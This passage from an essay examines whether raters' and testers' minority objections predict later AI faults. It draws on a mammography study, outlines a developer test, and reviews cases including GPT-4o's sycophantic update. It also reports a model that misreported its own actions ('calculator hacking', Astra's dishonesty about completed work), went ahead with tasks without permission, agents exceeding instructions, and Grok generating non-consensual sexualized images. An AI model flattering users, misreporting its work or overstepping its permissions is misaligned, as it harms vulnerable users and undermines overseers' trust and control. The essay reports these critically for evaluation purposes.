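This study meets all three conditions. The radiologists recorded their suspicions first, the diagnoses came later, and the women whose mammograms raised no suspicion provide a comparison. Women were later diagnosed with cancer at more than twice the usual rate if only one radiologist had been suspicious and the program had dismissed that suspicion. Of the cancers that the program found at screening through recall, 23% had looked suspicious to only one of the two radiologists, so a rule requiring both to be suspicious would have missed them.

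The dismissed suspicions would still have been a weak warning of later cancer. About 79 women would have needed another examination for each later cancer, and 88% of the later cancers occurred in women outside this group, mostly where neither radiologist had seen anything suspicious. Discussion also separated stronger suspicions from weaker ones, since those that led to a recall were about six times as likely to reveal a cancer as the dismissed ones were to precede one. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening the dismissed group again after one year, but warn that this could increase false alarms and radiologists' workload.

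The radiologist may not always have seen the cancer that appeared later. The study followed women rather than individual breasts, so some cancers may have developed in the other breast or in a different spot. Similarly, if a rater objected to one answer about disability and the model later failed on a different question about disability, the objection would have identified the right subject but not the fault.

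The comparison with AI raters is imperfect mainly because doctors can confirm a cancer by examining tissue, while no such test exists for a demeaning joke or an overcautious refusal. If reviewers overlook the same faults as the original majority, they will record that nothing went wrong, and a correct dissent will look like a false alarm. The radiologists were also specialists looking for one disease, and half of them read about 3,000 examinations or more a year. Raters have less training and object for many reasons, including length and format. The study shows that a dismissed expert opinion can help predict later findings, but its rates are weak evidence of how often a rater's objection would.

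### A test that a developer could run

A developer could follow rater dissent in much the same way:

1. Before launch, the developer stores every individual rating with its date, the rater's reason and an anonymous rater number, and does so before any filtering removes frequent dissenters.
2. The developer sorts the rated items into topics and fixes the alarm rule in writing. The rule might flag a topic if at least two raters called the same answer harmful on three or more items. The developer also fixes what will count as a fault and how long the test will run.
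3. After launch, one team collects user complaints and a random sample of conversations. Complaints alone would miss harms that people don't recognize or report.
4. Reviewers who can't see the original ratings decide which answers are value errors. They include members of the groups that an answer may harm, and the developer keeps each reviewer's verdict as well as the majority's.
5. Only then does the developer match the faults with the alarms.

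The results that matter are sensitivity, precision and lead time. A rule that flags 10% of topics will catch about 10% of the faulty ones by chance, so only a sensitivity (the share of faulty topics flagged) above 10% is evidence that dissent predicts faults. The developer should compare precision, the share of flagged topics that turn out to be faulty, with the share of all topics that do. Lead time is the number of days between the alarm and the first confirmed fault. An alarm helps to prevent harm only if the lead time is longer than it takes to investigate and fix the fault.

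The test needs enough faulty topics to rule out luck. Suppose the rule flags 10% of all topics but 25% of the faulty ones. With 40 faulty topics, a developer could require that the rule had flagged at least eight. A rule that flagged 10% of topics at random would pass that test about 4% of the time, and this rule would pass 82% of the time. With only ten faulty topics, the developer would have to require at least four to keep the random rule's chance of passing below 5%, and this rule would then pass just 22% of the time.

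*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety testing in general. Early drug regulators treated small trials that showed no harm as evidence of safety. They required trials that were large enough and planned in advance only after disasters such as thalidomide.

OpenAI researchers have forecast faults before a model's release and checked the forecasts afterward, though without using human dissent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an existing model and had a new model write the next answer. An AI grader estimated how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur. For GPT-5.4, the team compared these estimates with real conversations from days 7 to 21 after release.

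Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehavior were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by half or more. Warnings based on rater dissent should also be compared with an assumption of no change, because a topic that caused trouble in the last model may well cause trouble in the next, whether or not raters disagree about it.

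The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2.

The study also shows why a developer should set the rules early. The team registered its forecasts before release, revised them afterwards without looking at the results, and then corrected two errors after seeing the results. In the comparison with OpenAI's usual test prompts, the probability of doing at least this well by chance was 13% for the registered forecasts, 0.6% after the revision and 4.7% after the corrections. Williams and colleagues report all three stages and don't treat the last result as confirmation.

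Finding enough faults would take a lot of work. Harassment was one of GPT-5.4's more common faults, but it appeared in only about 63 of every 100,000 answers, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain one case or none. A developer would need an AI grader to search a much larger sample before people reviewed the results. Williams and colleagues used the same kind of grader before and after release, so any harm the grader doesn't detect would be missing from both the forecast and the check. Human reviewers should also read some of the answers that the grader passed.

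If a developer fixes a problem because raters objected, the fault never appears and their dissent looks like a false alarm. But ignoring serious objections to keep the experiment clean would be hard to justify. The Norwegian program suggests a compromise in which the developer reviews every alarm, acts on those it upholds, and tracks whether faults later appear in the topics whose alarms it dismissed and in topics that drew no dissent.

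A developer that has kept individual ratings and incident reports for an older model could use them for a first test of whether disagreement predicts later faults, without waiting for a new launch. The analysts would have to decide what disagreement counts as a warning before they read the incident reports, and they would have to include the ratings that the developer originally filtered out.

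## Cases in which a few people saw the problem first

Until developers publish tests of that kind, the evidence that dissent can come before harm is limited to individual cases. Employees noticed a problem before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025, and others noticed one months before a wave of sexualized images from the chatbot Grok caused an international scandal. In both cases, the published evidence is what staff and users said about a product. None of it describes raters disagreeing over an item, so the cases show more about how companies treat early objections than about what rating data contain.

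### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

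When an answer flatters a user, that user's thumbs-up also counts as a rating. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A separate rater has less reason to be pleased when an answer calls someone else's business idea brilliant.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the update. Results on its stored test questions generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. They were also more likely to return each day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.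 None of the checks required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

An average over users also tends to hide harm to a few of them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people, too few to noticeably affect the average even if the new version were dangerous for all of them.

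In the remaining check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced model designers talk to the new model at length. Some of them were the testers who found it slightly off. According to OpenAI, none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but in their remarks the testers apparently didn't connect that risk to what felt off.

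OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions were reason enough to withhold an update with good results, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

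OpenAI now calls the launch a mistake, but it described the decision as a choice between launching and withholding. The testers' vague remark was weak grounds for withholding months of work. It was a much better reason to ask them for the conversations that had felt wrong and have other people read them. That would have taken hours and might have produced specific evidence of a problem.

### What the testers flagged

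Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account of the testing. They report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the discussion took place outside the formal testing. OpenAI had too little information to know what to fix if the testers said only that the model felt off, but if they named the fault, OpenAI overruled a correct and specific warning.

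Both accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. OpenAI published its version a week after the launch, when memories were fresh, but it had a reason to say that nobody had clearly warned it. The employees' version appeared seven months after the launch, when everyone knew what the fault had been, and they may have remembered a vague unease as something more definite. Retelling can also make a warning sound stronger. The Decoder, summarizing the Times investigation, wrote that the team had "warned against the release", which is more than Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported.

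Messages from April 2025 could settle the question. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

The testers' unease also covered only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The version that the testers doubted was available for only about four days, so most of these crises probably involved other versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no objection from the testers to the March version. One early sign came from users in March, when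 Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

### What became of OpenAI's promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its corrective actions.

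By that autumn, OpenAI had made some of the promised changes by creating tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for responses to mental health problems. With such tests, a developer relies less on testers being able to put their impressions into words.

In August 2026, one of the newer tests showed a possible problem shortly before OpenAI was due to replace ChatGPT's default models. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the update, describes long simulated conversations in which an AI model plays a difficult user. In conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of responses from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant increase. Tests with real users showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI launched the model while promising to investigate why the results differed.

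As in April 2025, good results from live users outweighed a warning from another source. But this time OpenAI had looked for the specific harm in the live tests. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, and a version from May had done worse on them, with 14.8% of its responses breaking the policy. The warning may have been a false alarm. Only scores were published, so readers can't tell whether any tester had doubts, and the report's table of contents has no section on sycophancy.

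The closest OpenAI has publicly come to keeping its promise was in September 2026, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, shortly before a planned October debut. They were concerned that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

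But Astra had also done poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. The researchers' concerns agreed with the measurements, whereas OpenAI's promise was about cases in which the two conflict. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press) that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Since OpenAI didn't release the model, nobody can check whether users would have encountered the faults the researchers feared.

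### An earlier warning at OpenAI

In 2020, OpenAI staff raised concerns about emotionally vulnerable users. Replika, an app that lets people create AI companions, was then using OpenAI's language model, and many of its users had fallen in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some staff thought it too risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

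Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't establish how much the objections influenced either decision. Krueger now says that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

Krueger identified a harm and gave evidence for it about five years before the crises of 2025. But the warning concerned an older model in another company's app, so Krueger was right about the danger without having seen the particular fault. The colleagues who disagreed gave more weight to adults' freedom. They had not overlooked anything, and a second look at the same evidence would not necessarily have changed their minds.

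### Grok and the sexualized images

Users of Elon Musk's social network X can call on Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, in public posts. In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images over the 11 days from December 29, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children (cited in Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Washington Post). Many of the images showed real women whom users had "undressed" without the women's consent. Officials in Britain, the European Union, India, Malaysia and Brazil were among those who condemned the images or demanded action (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, Associated Press).

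Several groups of people had noticed related problems earlier, but most of their accounts became public only after the scandal:

| When | Who | What they noticed or warned about | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Staff who helped train Grok | A waiver asked them to accept work with sexual and disturbing content, which alarmed some of them | Early 2026 |
| From spring 2025 | A worker on the image generator | Users often asked Grok to "undress" someone, and it complied about 90% of the time by the worker's estimate | Early 2026 |
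| June 2025 | Users of X | Grok was editing photos of real women to undress them | At the time, including in a post with over 27 million views |
| By September 2025 | Current and former xAI workers | They met sexually explicit material at work, some of it AI-generated images of child abuse | September 2025 |
| Date unknown | Safety teams at X | They told management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities | Early 2026 |

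The September accounts come from Business Insider (2025). Of more than 30 workers it interviewed, 12 had encountered explicit material, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. They described their jobs to reporters, but the summaries of the story don't establish whether they had also warned their managers. The safety teams repeatedly warned management in meetings and messages. But Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to two unnamed people and give no dates, so it is unclear how long before the December change the warnings began.

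The accounts came before the wave of images, but the harm had already begun. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, found that people had been using Grok's account on X to make sexually explicit fakes of real people since summer 2025. An attentive company could still have prevented a great deal of harm in September, because the number of images rose sharply after the editing tools reached everyone on X.

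The warnings to management were specific, unlike those about GPT-4o, so the companies failed mainly in how they responded. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, and three senior employees responsible for safety and model behavior announced their departures in early December. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions. Musk has said that he is not aware of Grok producing any naked images of minors, and that Grok refuses illegal requests.

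Many of the workers were raters, because xAI employs hundreds of "AI tutors" to label Grok's outputs. Yet their labels may not show their objections. At first, xAI told people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, and skipped items have no labels. By summer 2025, according to one worker, labeling AI-generated nudes was acceptable. But raters who only apply the company's policy can't use their labels to say that the company shouldn't make such images at all. To notice this kind of dissent, a developer needs to let raters comment on the task itself.

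### Tweets in African American English

In 2019, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Maarten Sap and colleagues, examined several widely used datasets of tweets that people had rated for offensive or hateful language. Raters had been more likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it contained features of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the bias and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in the dialect or came from someone who identified as African American.

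Sap and colleagues then showed tweets in the dialect to new raters and told some of them the author's likely dialect. Those raters were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive. Many of the original labels had therefore depended on what raters knew about the dialect, and a moderation system built on those labels would have silenced the people it was partly meant to protect.

This is strong evidence that widely accepted labels were wrong or contested, and that models learned the error. But Sap and colleagues found the bias by comparing dialects and running a new experiment, not from objections by a minority of the original raters, so it isn't a case of recorded dissent. Speakers of the dialect might well have objected if they had been on the panels. That is a guess, but researchers could test it in any of the datasets that kept individual ratings, by checking whether panels split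 more often over tweets in the dialect. The bias came to light only after other researchers had started using the data.

The helpful dissent here would have been a vote of "not offensive". A rule that sends an item to review whenever one rater flags it as harmful would not have picked out that vote. A developer who acted on such flags without reviewing them would have made the bias worse, because more tweets in the dialect would have counted as offensive.

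### Objections that pointed the wrong way

News reports seldom cover objections that turn out to be unfounded, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe two cases in which a plausible warning would have misled a developer who acted on it without checking.

In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a new voice for ChatGPT that sighed and paused for breath. The testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. These reactions suggested that the voice might make people emotionally dependent, though nobody had objected to it. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

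Removing the voice would therefore have done little good. The study found that heavy use was a more useful warning sign, though poor mental health may also lead people to use a chatbot more. The suspicion was wrong but worth investigating, because it led the researchers to look at an outcome that OpenAI had never studied.

The other episode followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The model validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users complained that it was cold and felt they had lost a friend. If OpenAI had treated these complaints as evidence of a fault and restored the old behavior, it would probably have made the model less safe.

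OpenAI partly accommodated the complaints. In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could act like a friend again. Customers can now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". Nobody has shown that these changes caused harm. The complaints also had some merit, since a person can miss a warm tone without wanting a chatbot to confirm their delusions.

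The testers' remarks about GPT-4o and the complaints about GPT-5 both concerned tone, but the testers found GPT-4o too warm, while the later complaints were that GPT-5 was too cold. A developer who knew only that some people disliked the tone couldn't have told which objection to act on. Popularity would have misled the developer both times, because users liked the sycophantic update in the A/B test, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users.

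### Choosing cases by their outcome

GPT-4o and Grok are well-known cases because harm followed. Reporters then went looking for warnings, and a thorough search will nearly always find one. If each employee had a 5% chance of remembering some doubt about a sound update, a reporter who interviewed 40 of them would find at least one doubter 87% of the time. Few reporters would conduct 40 interviews about an update that caused no trouble, so doubts about such updates stay unknown.

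Vague doubts may be very common. Lambert writes that models often behave oddly during development and that it can be hard to work out what is wrong with them. Many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because it hallucinated and behaved strangely, but Lambert considers those problems minor. A tester who said Claude 3.7 felt off would have been right, but the fault was much smaller than the one in GPT-4o.

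Looking only at harmful updates can make testers' doubts seem like a more reliable warning than they are. Suppose a company releases 20 updates, testers say 12 of them feel off, and three of the 20 turn out to be harmful. If testers had doubts about all three, a history of the harmful updates would find an ignored warning every time, but it would leave out the nine harmless updates that testers also said felt off. Even if the testers' doubts had nothing to do with harm, all three harmful updates would be among the 12 by chance about 19% of the time.

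The published cases probably also leave out problems that a company quietly fixed because someone objected, since there is usually no harm to report. Astra became news only because OpenAI canceled a major release. Harms that nobody objected to beforehand are probably missing too, because they aren't told as stories about ignored warnings. Leaving out the successes makes dissent look less useful than it is, while leaving out false alarms and unforeseen harms makes it look more useful. Nobody can tell from the published cases which effect is larger.

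The GPT-4o case alone shows that a model can have a serious value error despite good test scores and satisfied users, and that some people may sense a problem the tests miss. The cases also show practical reasons why warnings fail, such as testers who can't describe what bothers them and safety teams who don't know whom to call. But a developer can't use these cases to estimate how often a vague objection will turn out to matter.

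To judge how reliably testers' objections predict problems, someone would also have to count the objections to updates that went well. OpenAI may be able to do this. In May 2025 it promised to weigh qualitative signals before every launch. If it has recorded those signals, it has a dated list of its testers' doubts about both harmless and harmful updates.
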